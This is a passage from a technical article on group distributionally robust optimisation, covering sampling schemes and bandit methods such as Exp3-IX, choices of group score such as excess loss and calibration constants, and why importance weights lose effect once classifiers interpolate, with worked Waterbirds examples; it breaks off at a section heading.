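Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm draws one group uniformly at each step. Multiplying the drawn group's observed loss by $m$ and setting the others to zero gives an unbiased estimate of all $m$ group losses. The algorithm leaves out the factor $m$, which amounts to using a smaller step size, but the factor still affects the bound on the excess loss. The estimates can be $m$ times as large as any real loss, which makes the bound $m$ times as large. Because the bound shrinks only with the square root of the number of steps, the same guarantee takes $m^2$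 times as many steps, and guaranteeing an excess loss of at most $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $m^2 \log m/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

The first algorithm in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) saves a factor of $m$ by drawing one example from every group in each round and updating all the weights together. No estimate is then larger than a real loss, so the algorithm needs on the order of $\log m/\varepsilon^2$ rounds and $m \log m/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Soma and colleagues proved that on some problems no algorithm can succeed with fewer than about $m/\varepsilon^2$ examples, so at most a factor of about $\log m$ could still be saved.

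The $m^2$ is an upper bound from one proof, so uniform sampling may need fewer examples. Zhang and colleagues note that capping the uniform sampler's loss estimates reduces the expected number of examples to order $m\log m/\varepsilon^2$.

A second way to save examples is to draw groups according to their current weights. The weight update then becomes a multi-armed bandit problem, because only the drawn group's loss is observed, just as a gambler facing several slot machines sees the payout only of the one just played. Soma and colleagues were the first to use bandit methods for group DRO. Their algorithm GDRO-EXP3 builds on EXP3, a standard bandit method that combines the multiplicative update with importance weights. It draws a group $i$ with probability $q_i$, takes an ordinary gradient step on one example from it, and multiplies $q_i$ by $\exp(\eta\,\ell/q_i)$, where $\ell$ is the example's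 loss.

Dividing by $q_i$ produces huge estimates for groups with little weight, but those estimates count for little in the regret. The variance term in the proof averages the squared estimates under the weights, which gives

$$\sum_g q_g \times q_g\left(\frac{\ell_g}{q_g}\right)^2 = \sum_g \ell_g^2 \le m M^2,$$

where the first $q_g$ is the group's weight in the average, the second is its chance of being drawn, and $M$ is the largest possible loss. The term grows with $m$ instead of $m^2$.

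The table compares how many examples are needed to guarantee an expected excess of at most 0.1. The numbers come from the formulas of Sagawa and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues, with the limits on losses, gradients and parameters all set to one. The two papers define the size of the parameter set slightly differently, so small differences between the numbers are not meaningful. Exp3-IX is the bandit method that Zhang and colleagues use.

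| Sampling | 4 groups | 64 groups |
|---|---|---|
| One group per step, drawn uniformly | 153,000 | 85 million |
| One example from every group per step | 38,000 | 1.3 million |
| One group per step, drawn by Exp3-IX | 38,000 | 460,000 |

With four groups, the bandit method has no advantage over drawing from every group. With 64 groups it needs about a third as many examples, because the number it needs is of order $(G^2D^2 + m\log m)/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $m(G^2D^2+\log m)/\varepsilon^2$ for drawing from every group. The term $G^2D^2$, built from the largest gradient and the size of the parameter set, reflects how hard the model is to train. Only the method that draws from every group multiplies this term by the number of groups, $m$.

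For a network trained on four groups, these counts favour balanced batches, which are simple and already contain every group. Bandit sampling becomes worth considering when there are more groups than examples that fit in a batch.

### One step of Exp3-IX

In GDRO-EXP3, a single draw can move almost all the weight to one group. Suppose the algorithm draws a group with a weight of 0.01, the loss is 0.8 and the step size is 0.1. The algorithm multiplies the group's weight by $\exp(0.1 \times 0.8/0.01) = \exp(8)$, about 2,981, and after rescaling the group has 97% of the weight. The step sizes in the theory are much smaller than 0.1, but jumps of this kind make plain EXP3 erratic from run to run.

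Exp3-IX (the letters IX stand for "implicit exploration") limits such jumps. It requires losses between 0 and 1 and adds a small constant $\gamma$ to the denominator. Take four groups with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a step size of $\eta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.05$. One step goes as follows:

1. Draw a group, using the weights as probabilities. Suppose that it is the fourth.
2. Draw one example from that group and compute its loss, say 0.8.
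3. Move the model by $-\alpha\nabla\ell$. The sampling has already accounted for the group weight, so the gradient needs no further factor.
4. Estimate how far the group's loss falls short of the maximum of 1:
$$\tilde s = \frac{1-\ell}{q+\gamma} = \frac{1-0.8}{0.1+0.05} = 1.33.$$
The estimate for every other group is zero.
5. Multiply the drawn group's weight by $\exp(-\eta\tilde s) = 0.875$ and rescale. The new weights are 0.405, 0.304, 0.203 and 0.089.

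The fourth group lost weight despite its high loss because every draw lowers the drawn group's weight unless the loss is exactly 1. A lower loss reduces the weight more, and a loss of 0.1 would have reduced it to 0.057. Without $\gamma$, each group's log-weight would fall by $\eta(1-L_g)$ per step on average, however often the algorithm drew it, so the average differences between the groups' log-weights would match those of the exact update.

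The constant $\gamma$ adds a little bias to the loss estimates but reduces their variance. It shrinks the estimate by a third for a group with a weight of 0.1, but by only a ninth for a group with a weight of 0.4. Low-weight groups therefore lose less weight than they should and stay in the sample a little longer, an effect called implicit exploration. The constant also caps the estimates, so the largest possible estimate at a weight of 0.01 is 17 instead of 100. An older variant, EXP3.P, controls the same risk by mixing in some uniform sampling and adding a bonus for rarely drawn groups.

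For $m$ groups and a run of $T$ steps, Zhang and colleagues set the step sizes to $\eta = \sqrt{\ln m/(mT)}$ and $\gamma = \eta/2$. With four groups and 38,000 steps, $\eta$ is about 0.003. They also give a version for runs of unknown length, which replaces $T$ with the current step number, so the step sizes shrink during training. The guarantee for this version holds at every step but is weaker by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the step number.

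### A gap in two earlier proofs

Zhang and colleagues chose Exp3-IX because the theory for simpler methods had a gap. Standard bandit proofs assume that losses are fixed in advance, whatever the algorithm chooses. In group DRO, each group's loss depends on the model, which depends on earlier weights, which in turn depend on earlier random draws. This makes the bandit problem non-oblivious.

Soma and colleagues used an analysis for the oblivious case, which bounds the expected excess loss against any mixture of groups fixed before the run starts. But the quantity of interest is the loss on whichever group is worst for the trained model, and that group can differ from run to run.

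Suppose a training procedure produces one of two models with equal probability. The first has a loss of 1 on group A and 0 on group B, and the second has the reverse. Each group's expected loss is 0.5, but the worst-group loss is 1 in every run. A limit on each group's expected loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the worst-group loss stays within the same limit.

Zhang and colleagues found a related problem in a 2022 method by Haghtalab and colleagues, which reuses examples to reduce the number it needs. The method draws one example from each of the $m$ groups and uses these examples to estimate the group losses over the next $m$ steps. By the third of those steps, the model depends on weights that the same examples helped to set. Its loss on those examples is therefore a biased estimate of the group loss, for the same reason that training loss understates test loss. In 2023, Haghtalab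 and colleagues replaced the reuse with a bandit algorithm.

Exp3-IX closes the gap because its estimates vary less, which gives bounds that hold with high probability in each run and for all groups at once, including whichever group ends up worst.

The gap is in the proofs, and the algorithms may still work. In Soma and colleagues' experiments on synthetic and real data, their methods outperformed the earlier group DRO algorithm. However, the gap casts doubt on their strongest result, which is for a second algorithm, GDRO-TINF. It replaces the entropy penalty on the weights with a Tsallis entropy penalty and solves a small equation at every step to rescale them. They state that it needs a number of samples with no $\log m$ factor, which matches their lower limit of order $m/\varepsilon^2$. Zhang and colleagues point out that bandit researchers have removed this factor only for oblivious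 problems, and that specialists conjecture it cannot be removed for non-oblivious ones.

### When the groups have different numbers of examples

The counts so far assume that more examples from a rare group are always available. Usually group $g$ has only $n_g$ examples, and the algorithm can use each one once. The simplest plan is to draw one example per group per round and stop when the smallest group runs out. On Waterbirds that takes 56 rounds and uses 224 of the 4,795 images. The excess loss is then proportional to $1/\sqrt{56}$ for every group, including the one with 3,498 images.

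To use the rest of the data, Zhang and colleagues consider including group $g$ in each round with probability $p_g = n_g/n_{\max}$, where $n_{\max}$ is the size of the largest group. Dividing by $p_g$ keeps the estimates unbiased but makes them up to 62 times as large on Waterbirds. The resulting guarantee is about eight times worse than the guarantee from stopping after 56 rounds, even though the algorithm uses far more data.

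Their solution is to leave out the division on purpose, so the algorithm solves the biased problem from the start of this section, with each group's loss scaled by $p_g$. They call this weighted group DRO. For group $g$, the error from optimisation shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{n_{\max}\log m}/n_g$. For the largest group, it shrinks almost as fast as it would if the model trained on that group alone. A group does better than under the simplest plan if it has at least $\sqrt{n_{\max}\, n_{\min}}$ examples, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group. On Waterbirds this threshold is about 443 images, so the two large groups do better and the two small ones do worse.

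A second algorithm draws on mini-batches. In each round it takes $n_g/n_{\min}$ examples from every group, which on Waterbirds means about 62 landbirds on land, 19 waterbirds on water, 3 landbirds on water and 1 waterbird on land. It averages the losses within each group, takes a trial step, computes the gradients at the trial point on a second set of examples, and uses those gradients to take the real step from the original position. Because each round uses two sets of examples, it runs for only 28 rounds. It also uses scale factors, but these range only from 1 for the smallest group to 4.4 for the largest. The error for group $g$ shrinks in proportion to $\left(1/n_{\min} + 1/\sqrt{n_g}\right)\log m$.

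The table applies these rates to Waterbirds, omitting constants and factors of $\log m$. The true errors could be several times larger, so only the pattern matters.

| Group | Images | Stop after 56 rounds | Random inclusion, no division | Mini-batches | Training on this group alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
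| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0.13 | 1.06 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The mini-batch method comes close to single-group training for every group, under the extra assumption that the losses have smooth gradients. This is a theoretical argument for using group means when every batch is certain to contain all the groups.

The guarantees bound a group's loss by the error in the table plus a benchmark the table omits, $v/p_g$, where $v$ is the best value of the scaled problem and $p_g$ is the group's scale factor. Under random inclusion, this benchmark is 62 times as high for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. If $v$ is 0.01, the rare group's loss is guaranteed only to be at most 0.62 plus the error in the table. The guarantee is useful only if a single model does well on all groups, so that $v$ is close to zero. A practitioner who wants to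 minimise worst-group error has little reason to accept the scaling, but one who wants each group's performance to reflect its amount of data may find it reasonable.

Neural-network training also breaks the budget assumption, because it passes over the same images many times. The algorithm in *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* uses the same sampling rule, one example from every group at each step, and adds repeated full passes over the data. Each step uses $m$ times as many examples as drawing a single one, but the steadier gradients more than make up for this, and the total computation is lower by a factor of $\sqrt m$ than for the best earlier method of this kind. The total is of order $m\sqrt{\bar n \ln m}/\varepsilon$, where $\bar n$ is the average group size. This is less than the $m \ln m/\varepsilon^2$ of ordinary sampling only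 when the target excess is below about $\sqrt{\ln m/\bar n}$, which is 0.034 on Waterbirds.

### Learning from several distributions

Multi-distribution learning, a problem in learning theory, is closely related to group DRO. The goal is to find one classifier whose largest error over $K$ distributions is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The VC dimension $d$ measures the complexity of the class of allowed classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of points that these classifiers can label in every possible way.

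Learning from a single distribution takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, so collecting that many from each of $K$ distributions would take $Kd/\varepsilon^2$. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán, 2024) reports that later work has settled the smallest possible number of examples at order $(d+K)/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. With $d = 1{,}000$, $K = 64$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 106,000 examples instead of 6.4 million, ignoring constants. As in the convex case, the difficulty of the model and the number of groups add instead of multiplying. The reduction depends on choosing the next example according to current losses, as the bandit methods do, which a fixed dataset only partly allows.

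In some systems the groups are physically separate, as when each of $m$ devices holds its own data. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization over Decentralized Networks* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats each device as a group. In one of its two designs, every device draws one example per round and sends the loss, a single number, to a small server. The server updates the group weights and sends each device its own weight, while the devices exchange the much larger model updates among themselves. Because every group contributes exactly one example per round, the log-weights need no correction for sampling frequency. The excess worst-group loss of each device's own averaged model shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log m/T}$ over $T$ rounds. Earlier methods for such networks had guarantees only for a version of the problem with a penalty on the weights, and only for an average of all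 the devices' models, which no single device has.

### Rates when only a few groups have high losses

The lower bound of order $m/\varepsilon^2$ comes from problems constructed so that the groups' losses are almost equal for every model, so an algorithm must sample every group heavily to learn which is worst. Nguyen and colleagues ask how many fewer samples are needed when the gaps between the groups' losses are large.

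They call a problem $(\lambda,\beta)$-sparse if, for every possible model, there is a set of at most $\beta$ groups whose losses all exceed those of the remaining groups by at least $\lambda$. Their algorithm first draws a fixed set of examples from each group. At every step it uses that set to estimate the current model's group losses, looks for a large gap between the ranked losses, and runs the bandit method only on the groups above the gap. If it finds no such gap, it keeps all the groups. Bandit theorists call this a sleeping bandit, because some options may be unavailable in a given round.

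For a model with $n$ parameters, the cost is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{m\,n}{\lambda^2} + \frac{G^2D^2+\beta}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term counts the initial examples and does not depend on the target accuracy. In the second term, $\beta$ replaces $m$. With 64 groups, 50 parameters, $G^2D^2=1$, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\beta = 4$, the formula gives 130,000 examples for $\varepsilon = 0.01$, compared with 650,000 without sparsity. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$ it gives 82,000, compared with 26,000 without sparsity, because the method uses more initial examples than it saves later.

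The first version of the algorithm requires $\lambda$ as an input. A second version finds a good value automatically, but its guarantee has one more logarithmic factor, and it searches the parameter space in a way that is impractical for large models. A third version is efficient to run, and the main term of its guarantee does not depend on $n$, but the guarantee holds only when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $\lambda$.

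Sparsity is a strong condition because the gap must exist for every model, including the best one. Minimising the worst-group loss tends to bring several groups to the same loss, and all the tied groups count toward $\beta$. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the condition held near the best model on high-dimensional problems, and their methods needed significantly fewer examples than the baselines. The dependence on $n$ rules out the first version for deep networks. A ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, so with 64 groups and a gap of 0.2, the first term alone would be about 40 billion examples.

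## Choosing the score that the weights respond to

Once the update corrects for sampling, each group's log-weight grows in proportion to its loss. But a high loss does not always mean that more training on the group would help. If annotators mislabel a random 30% of a group's examples in a two-class task, no model can have an expected cross-entropy loss below 0.61 on new examples from that group. For a group with 5% mislabelled, the limit is 0.20. An update that uses raw losses keeps adding weight to the noisier group even after the model has learned all it can about that group.

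The group score, the number that goes into the exponential, can be something other than the raw loss. Most of the alternatives below add a constant to the group's loss or subtract one from it. This does not change the loss's gradient, so it affects the model only through the group weights.

### Excess loss

Consider two groups with these losses:

| | Current loss | Best achievable loss | Excess loss |
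|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Group B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

More weight on A can lower its loss by at most 0.05, while B's loss could fall by 0.50. If the weights start equal and the losses stay constant, 100 updates with a step size of 0.1 give A 92% of the weight when the score is the raw loss, but give B 99% when it is the excess loss.

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, proposed training on the excess loss:

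$$\min_\theta \max_g \left[L_g(\theta) - r_g\right], \qquad r_g = \min_{\theta'} L_g(\theta').$$

The baseline $r_g$ is the lowest loss that a model of the same kind can reach if it serves only group $g$. The difference between the model's loss on group $g$ and $r_g$ is called "regret", but it is a separate quantity from the regret of the group weights.

In the main example, a model outputs a single guess, either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared distance from that guess to the true value. The true value is always 0.1 in one group, and in the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

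| Guess | Loss, constant group | Loss, random group | Worst loss | Worst excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Randomness adds 0.25 to the second group's loss, whatever the guess. Minimising the worst loss therefore gives a guess of 0.6, while minimising the worst excess loss gives 0.3. Compared with 0.3, a guess of 0.6 lowers the random group's loss by 0.03 and raises the constant group's loss by 0.21.

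Excess loss is also easier to estimate, because noise that affects both the model and the baseline partly cancels. For squared loss and a convex set of models (one that contains the average of any two of its members), Agarwal and Zhang prove that the error from having only $n$ examples shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. They also give an example where the error in the worst raw loss shrinks no faster than $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$. With 10,000 examples and constants ignored, these rates are about 0.0001 and 0.03.

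Minimising excess loss can also select a poor model, as another of their examples shows. Three models have losses of 0, 0.5 and slightly more than 0.5 on one group, and 1, 0.9 and 0.4 on another. The best achievable losses are 0 and 0.4, so the second model has a worst excess of 0.5 and the third has slightly more. Minimising the worst excess loss therefore selects the second model, which is barely better than the third on the first group and much worse on the second. Minimising the worst raw loss selects the third, which is arguably the right choice. The two criteria disagree because the first model sets a baseline of zero on the first group, which no model can approach while also doing well on the second.

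### Estimating the best achievable loss

$r_g$ is not known in advance, so Agarwal and Zhang estimate it by fitting a model to each group alone. Each round of their algorithm fits a model to the whole dataset under the current group weights, then multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of a step size times that group's excess loss. They suggest running as many rounds as the square of the number of examples, which for Waterbirds would mean fitting about 23 million models.

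Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, replaced the repeated fitting with gradient steps. Their simplest version has three stages:

1. Train a separate model on each of the $m$ groups for $T$ steps, using one new example per step.
2. Measure each model's loss on $T$ further examples from its group.
3. Run group DRO for $T$ rounds with one example from every group per round, subtracting the measured losses from the scores.

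The first version takes $3mT$ examples, and for convex losses its error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{\log m/T}$, the same rate as for ordinary group DRO. A second version trains the $m$ group models alongside the main one, so it can return a usable model at any time. In each round, the score is the main model's loss on an example minus the loss of the group's own model on the same example. A mislabelled example tends to raise both losses, so much of its effect cancels. This version requires training $m$ extra models, so Waterbirds, which has four groups, needs five networks instead of one.

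These baselines are least reliable for rare groups. A model trained on few examples does not reach the best achievable loss, so the baseline is too high and the group's excess loss is underestimated. For unequal group sizes, Zhang and colleagues use half of each group's examples to estimate its baseline. With their limits on gradients and parameters set to one, the expected error of the baseline is at most $2/\sqrt{n_g}$. This bound is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land.

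With very many groups, training a separate reference model for each takes too much compute, and Zhang and colleagues describe a version in which one reference model supplies every group's baseline. They suggest the model with the lowest average loss across the groups as a possible reference. Work on choosing pretraining data for language models uses this version. An ordinary ERM model, which minimises average loss over examples instead, is a risky choice of reference when the aim is to reduce worst-group error. In the earlier example, model A has errors of 1% on the common group and 60% on the rare one, and model B has errors of 2% and 10%. A has the lower average error over all examples, so ERM would make it the reference. A's excess error would then be zero on both groups. B is 1 point worse on the common group and 50 points better on the rare one, so its worst excess would be 1 point.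 Minimising the worst excess would therefore select A, because A's failure on the rare group has become the baseline. Weighting the two groups equally avoids this here, because B's errors average 6% and A's average 30.5%, which makes B the reference.

### Calibration constants

The baseline can be any constant, not only the best achievable loss. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, study the objective $\max_g\,[L_g(\theta) - r_g]$ with arbitrary constants $r_g$, which they call calibration constants. Ordinary group DRO is the case where all the constants are equal. In one of their examples, a linear classifier trained by ERM correctly classifies 97% of a majority group and 58% of a minority group. Group DRO changes these figures to 83% and 82%. Whether a 24-point gain for the minority justifies a 14-point loss for the majority is a judgement about which outcomes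 are acceptable, and using equal constants makes that judgement implicitly.

For regression, Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann instead used the variance of the target within each group, which needs no extra models. Their choice amounts to maximising the smallest amount of variance that the model explains in any group.

The constants can also be chosen to justify almost any result. Słowik and Bottou prove that any local minimum of the loss under fixed group weights, including the weights of ERM, is also a local minimum of the calibrated problem if each $r_g$ equals the model's loss on group $g$ at that minimum. In the toy problem with groups at $-1$ and $+1$, ERM settles at $\theta = -0.98$ with losses of 0.0004 and 3.92. With these two losses as constants, both scores are zero at $\theta = -0.98$, and moving in either direction raises one of them. The ERM solution therefore minimises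 the worst-group score, although the small group's loss is still 3.92.

### When a baseline excuses bad data

A group's best achievable loss can be high because the task is ambiguous, as when experts disagree about the correct label, or because the developers collected poor data, for example with bad cameras. Subtracting the baseline treats these cases alike. If bad cameras cause group A's baseline of 0.80, its excess loss of 0.05 suggests that the model serves the group well, but the people in it still get a system with a loss of 0.85.

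This objection is a reason to fix the data, but not to go back to raw loss. No reweighting can take group A below 0.80 with the same data and kind of model. Słowik and Bottou point out that when one group's data are deficient, plain group DRO optimises for that group alone, which helps it slightly and makes results much worse for everyone else. They add that a system with poor average performance may never be used, which could reduce interest in building, for example, voice assistants that understand minority accents.

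They recommend a sequence of steps that deals with the baselines before any robust training:

1. Identify the groups at risk.
2. Find the best performance that the chosen kind of model can reach on each group alone.
3. Decide whether those performances are acceptable. If they are not, find out why (too little data, an unsuitable model) and fix the cause before using group DRO.
4. Train one model with the best achievable losses as calibration constants.
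5. Deploy it on a trial basis, examine the examples it handles worst, and start again if they reveal a group that the first step missed.

When a group has little data, the second step can also use examples from the other groups. Słowik and Bottou suggest training with a weight of one on the group's own examples and a smaller weight on all others, tuned for the group's performance on held-out data. This should bring the baseline closer to the loss that is achievable for the group. Developers should still report each group's raw loss next to its excess loss, because a group's excess loss can be low even when its baseline is unacceptably high.

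### Adjusting for group size

Because models generalise worse on small groups, two groups with the same training loss can have very different test losses. Sagawa and colleagues add an estimate of the generalisation gap (test loss minus training loss) to each group's score:

$$\text{score}_g = L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}.$$

Here $L_g$ is the training loss, $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, and $C$ is a constant to tune. The square root comes from the general form of theoretical bounds on the gap. For Waterbirds, the adjustments are:

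| Group | Images | $C = 2$ | $C = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

At $C = 2$, waterbirds on land and landbirds on land have equal scores when the training loss for the waterbirds is 0.23 lower. If the two training losses stay equal, the weight on the waterbirds relative to the landbirds doubles about every 300 steps at a step size of 0.01. The same adjustment would have no effect in ERM, because adding a constant to an average loss does not change which model minimises it.

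Sagawa and colleagues tested the adjustment on group DRO models with a strong penalty on large parameters:

| Benchmark | Worst-group accuracy, unadjusted → adjusted | Average accuracy, unadjusted → adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.6% → 90.5% | 96.6% → 93.7% |
| CelebA | 86.7% → 87.8% | 93.5% → 93.4% |

On Waterbirds, the adjustment removed more than a third of the worst group's errors but lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. The 1.1-point gain on CelebA is too small to count as evidence that the adjustment helps, since they report a standard deviation of 2.3 points for the worst-group accuracy of a similar CelebA model. They attribute the smaller gain to the penalty, which had already made the generalisation gaps of the CelebA groups more alike. They did not test the adjustment on MultiNLI, where stronger penalties did not help.

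On Waterbirds, worst-group validation accuracy was highest with $C = 2$, where the four groups had similar accuracies. With $C = 0$, waterbirds on land had a large generalisation gap, which lowered worst-group accuracy. With $C = 4$, the adjustment overcompensated, so small groups such as waterbirds on land did better at the expense of large ones such as landbirds on land. Tuning $C$ therefore requires a validation set with group labels and enough examples of the rare groups to measure their accuracy.

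The adjustment also works with excess loss, where the score becomes $L_g - r_g + C/\sqrt{n_g}$. Small groups' baselines tend to be too high, and the added term partly offsets this.

A variant by Agarwal and Zhang treats small groups in the opposite way, dividing each group's excess loss by a factor that grows as the group gets rarer. This keeps a group with very uncertain estimates from weakening the guarantee for the others. Applied to Waterbirds, their formula gives a factor of about 1.2 for landbirds on land and 10.5 for waterbirds on land, so the same excess loss would count almost nine times less for waterbirds on land. Like the scale factors in weighted group DRO, this works against lowering worst-group error.

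### Averaging the *k* worst groups

If one group is an outlier and nobody can estimate its baseline, another option is to cap its weight, as Soma and colleagues do. In the 2024 paper that also uses Exp3-IX, Zhang and colleagues minimise the average loss of the $k$ groups with the highest losses. This is equivalent to the usual problem with no group weight allowed above $1/k$:

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta), \qquad 0 \le q_g \le \frac{1}{k}, \quad \sum_g q_g = 1.$$

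With $k = 1$ this is group DRO, and with $k$ equal to the number of groups it is the plain average of the group losses. After each multiplicative update, a projection sets any weight above $1/k$ to $1/k$ and scales up the others so that the weights sum to one, repeating if another weight then exceeds $1/k$. In the earlier four-group example, ten steps at a step size of 0.5 gave weights of 0.004, 0.047, 0.943 and 0.006. Projecting these with $k = 2$ gives 0.035, 0.412, 0.500 and 0.053.

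Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with 16 coins, each of which is a group. Each coin gives 1 or 0, and the model makes one guess for all of them under squared loss. The outlier is a fair coin, and the other 15 give 1 with probabilities 0.86, 0.87 and so on up to 1. The table adds the result of minimising the worst excess loss, which follows from the same formulas.

| Objective | Best guess | Loss on the fair coin | Average loss on the other 15 |
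|---|---|---|---|
| Worst loss | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average of the 5 worst losses | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Worst excess loss | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

A guess of 0.5 is best for the fair coin, but it gives every coin a loss of 0.25, including the one that always gives 1. Both alternatives slightly increase the loss on the fair coin and more than halve the average loss on the others.

They also tested the method on synthetic data with 20 groups, training a linear classifier with 1,000 features. The correct classifiers for the groups were similar, but only 60% of the labels were right in the outlier group, compared with 85% to 95% in the others. Group DRO put all its weight on the outlier. With $k = 3$, the method's loss on the outlier was about 0.06 higher than group DRO's, while its average loss on the other 19 groups was about 0.12 lower. The method was designed for this kind of data,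 and the comparison did not include excess loss, so it does not establish whether the method or excess loss handles noisy groups better.

The cap applies whatever the reason for a group's high loss, so if the group with the highest loss is rare and badly served, not just noisy, the cap weakens the protection that group DRO is meant to provide. An average can also hide a failure, since losses of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1 average 0.4. With only a few groups, $k = 2$ already limits the worst group to half the weight, so the method is better suited to problems with many groups.

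### Matching the score to the situation

| Situation | Score or limit | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups have similar noise and similar sizes | Raw loss | Group labels | One noisy group takes most of the weight |
| Some groups are inherently noisier | Excess loss | A baseline for each group, usually from a separate model | Baselines that are too high for rare groups |
| Noise differs, but there are too many groups for separate models | Loss minus that of a shared reference model | One extra model | The reference model's failures become the standard |
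| People have agreed on what performance is acceptable for each group | Loss minus chosen constants | A decision that the developers can defend | Constants that justify the existing disparity |
| Some groups are so small that the model overfits them | Raw or excess loss plus $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ | Group-labelled validation data for tuning $C$ | Worse results on large groups if $C$ is too large |
| There are many groups, and a few may be outliers with unknown baselines | Raw loss, with no weight above $1/k$ | A choice of $k$ | Less protection for a group that really is badly served |
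| One group's data are too poor for any model to do well | None until the data improve | Better data | Training hides the problem |

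## Stopping and regularising before the network fits every example

Every group score is based on the training loss, which a large network can bring close to zero on every training example. Once the network interpolates its training data in this way, extra weight on one group only multiplies a loss that is already tiny. When Sagawa and colleagues trained on CelebA with standard settings, training accuracy was at least 99.9% in every group, but worst-group test accuracy was 41.1%.

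Fitting too closely can also make worst-group accuracy collapse, when the network memorises rare examples that it sees many times.

### Why different weightings lead to the same model

Losses are never negative, so a model with zero loss on every example minimises both the worst-group loss and the weighted loss, whatever the weights. A large network can represent many such models, all with the same weighted loss, so which one training reaches depends on the path it takes.

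For a linear model with more parameters than examples and a squared loss, we can work out where that path ends. Leaving out a constant factor, each gradient step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \sum_i w_i\,(\theta\cdot x_i - y_i)\,x_i .$$

Every step adds multiples of the training inputs $x_i$ to $\theta$. If $\theta$ starts at zero, it remains a sum of such multiples, and when the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such sum fits all the labels. If training reaches zero loss, the weights therefore affect the path and speed of training but not the final $\theta$. This holds even if the weights change at every step, so it applies to group DRO as well as fixed importance weights.

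Cross-entropy behaves a little differently because it never reaches zero. Once a linear classifier gets every example right, scaling up its parameters always lowers the loss, so the parameters grow without limit. Their direction converges to the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) gives a short argument for why whole-number weights cannot change this direction. A weight of 3 has the same effect as three copies of an example, and copies do not move the maximum-margin boundary.

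Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved the result for any weights between $1/M$ and $M$. After $t$ steps, the distance between the classifier's direction and the maximum-margin direction is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\ln n + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^*\,\|\,w) + M}{\gamma^* \ln t},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $\gamma^*$ is the largest possible margin and $w$ holds the weights, rescaled to sum to one. The shares $p^*$ describe how much each example contributes to the maximum-margin solution, and only the examples nearest the boundary contribute. Weights close to $p^*$ have a low relative entropy $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ and speed up convergence. Weights far from $p^*$ slow it down, but the destination is the same.

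When no linear classifier can separate the data, the weights continue to affect the solution. Xu and colleagues split such a dataset into a separable part and a remainder, and show that the solution on the remainder depends on the weights however long training lasts. The weights matter as long as the model has to make some mistakes, because they set how much each mistake adds to the loss.

### A case with two examples

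The effect is easy to see with a classifier that has a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$. It computes the score $ax + b$ and predicts the common class when the score is positive. The training data consists of one common example at $x = 1$ and one rare example at $x = -1$, and the rare example has a weight of 8. With an exponential loss, which has the same kind of tail as cross-entropy, the weighted loss is

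$$e^{-(a+b)} + 8\,e^{-(a-b)}.$$

For any slope, the best intercept is $b = -\tfrac12\ln 8 \approx -1.04$, which puts the boundary at $x = 1.04/a$. Without weights the boundary would be at zero, so the weight moves it toward the common example and gives more of the line to the rare class. But gradient descent keeps increasing the slope, which moves the boundary back toward zero. The table shows gradient descent starting from a slope of zero and the best intercept, with a learning rate of 0.1.

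| Steps (approximate) | Slope | Weighted loss | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| 260 | 5 | 0.038 | 0.21 |
| 39,000 | 10 | 0.00026 | 0.10 |
| 860 million | 20 | 0.00000001 | 0.05 |

Multiplying an example's exponential loss by 8 is the same as subtracting $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ from its margin, since $8e^{-m} = e^{-(m-2.08)}$. The margin $m$ is the score, with its sign reversed for the rare class. A shift of 2 is large when the margins are around 2 and negligible when they are around 20.

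The weight also loses its effect slowly. In the table, moving the boundary from 0.10 to 0.05 takes about 22,000 times as many steps as it took to reach 0.10. The limit is therefore a poor guide to short runs, and only experiments can establish how quickly the effect fades in practice.

### How long the effect lasts in neural networks

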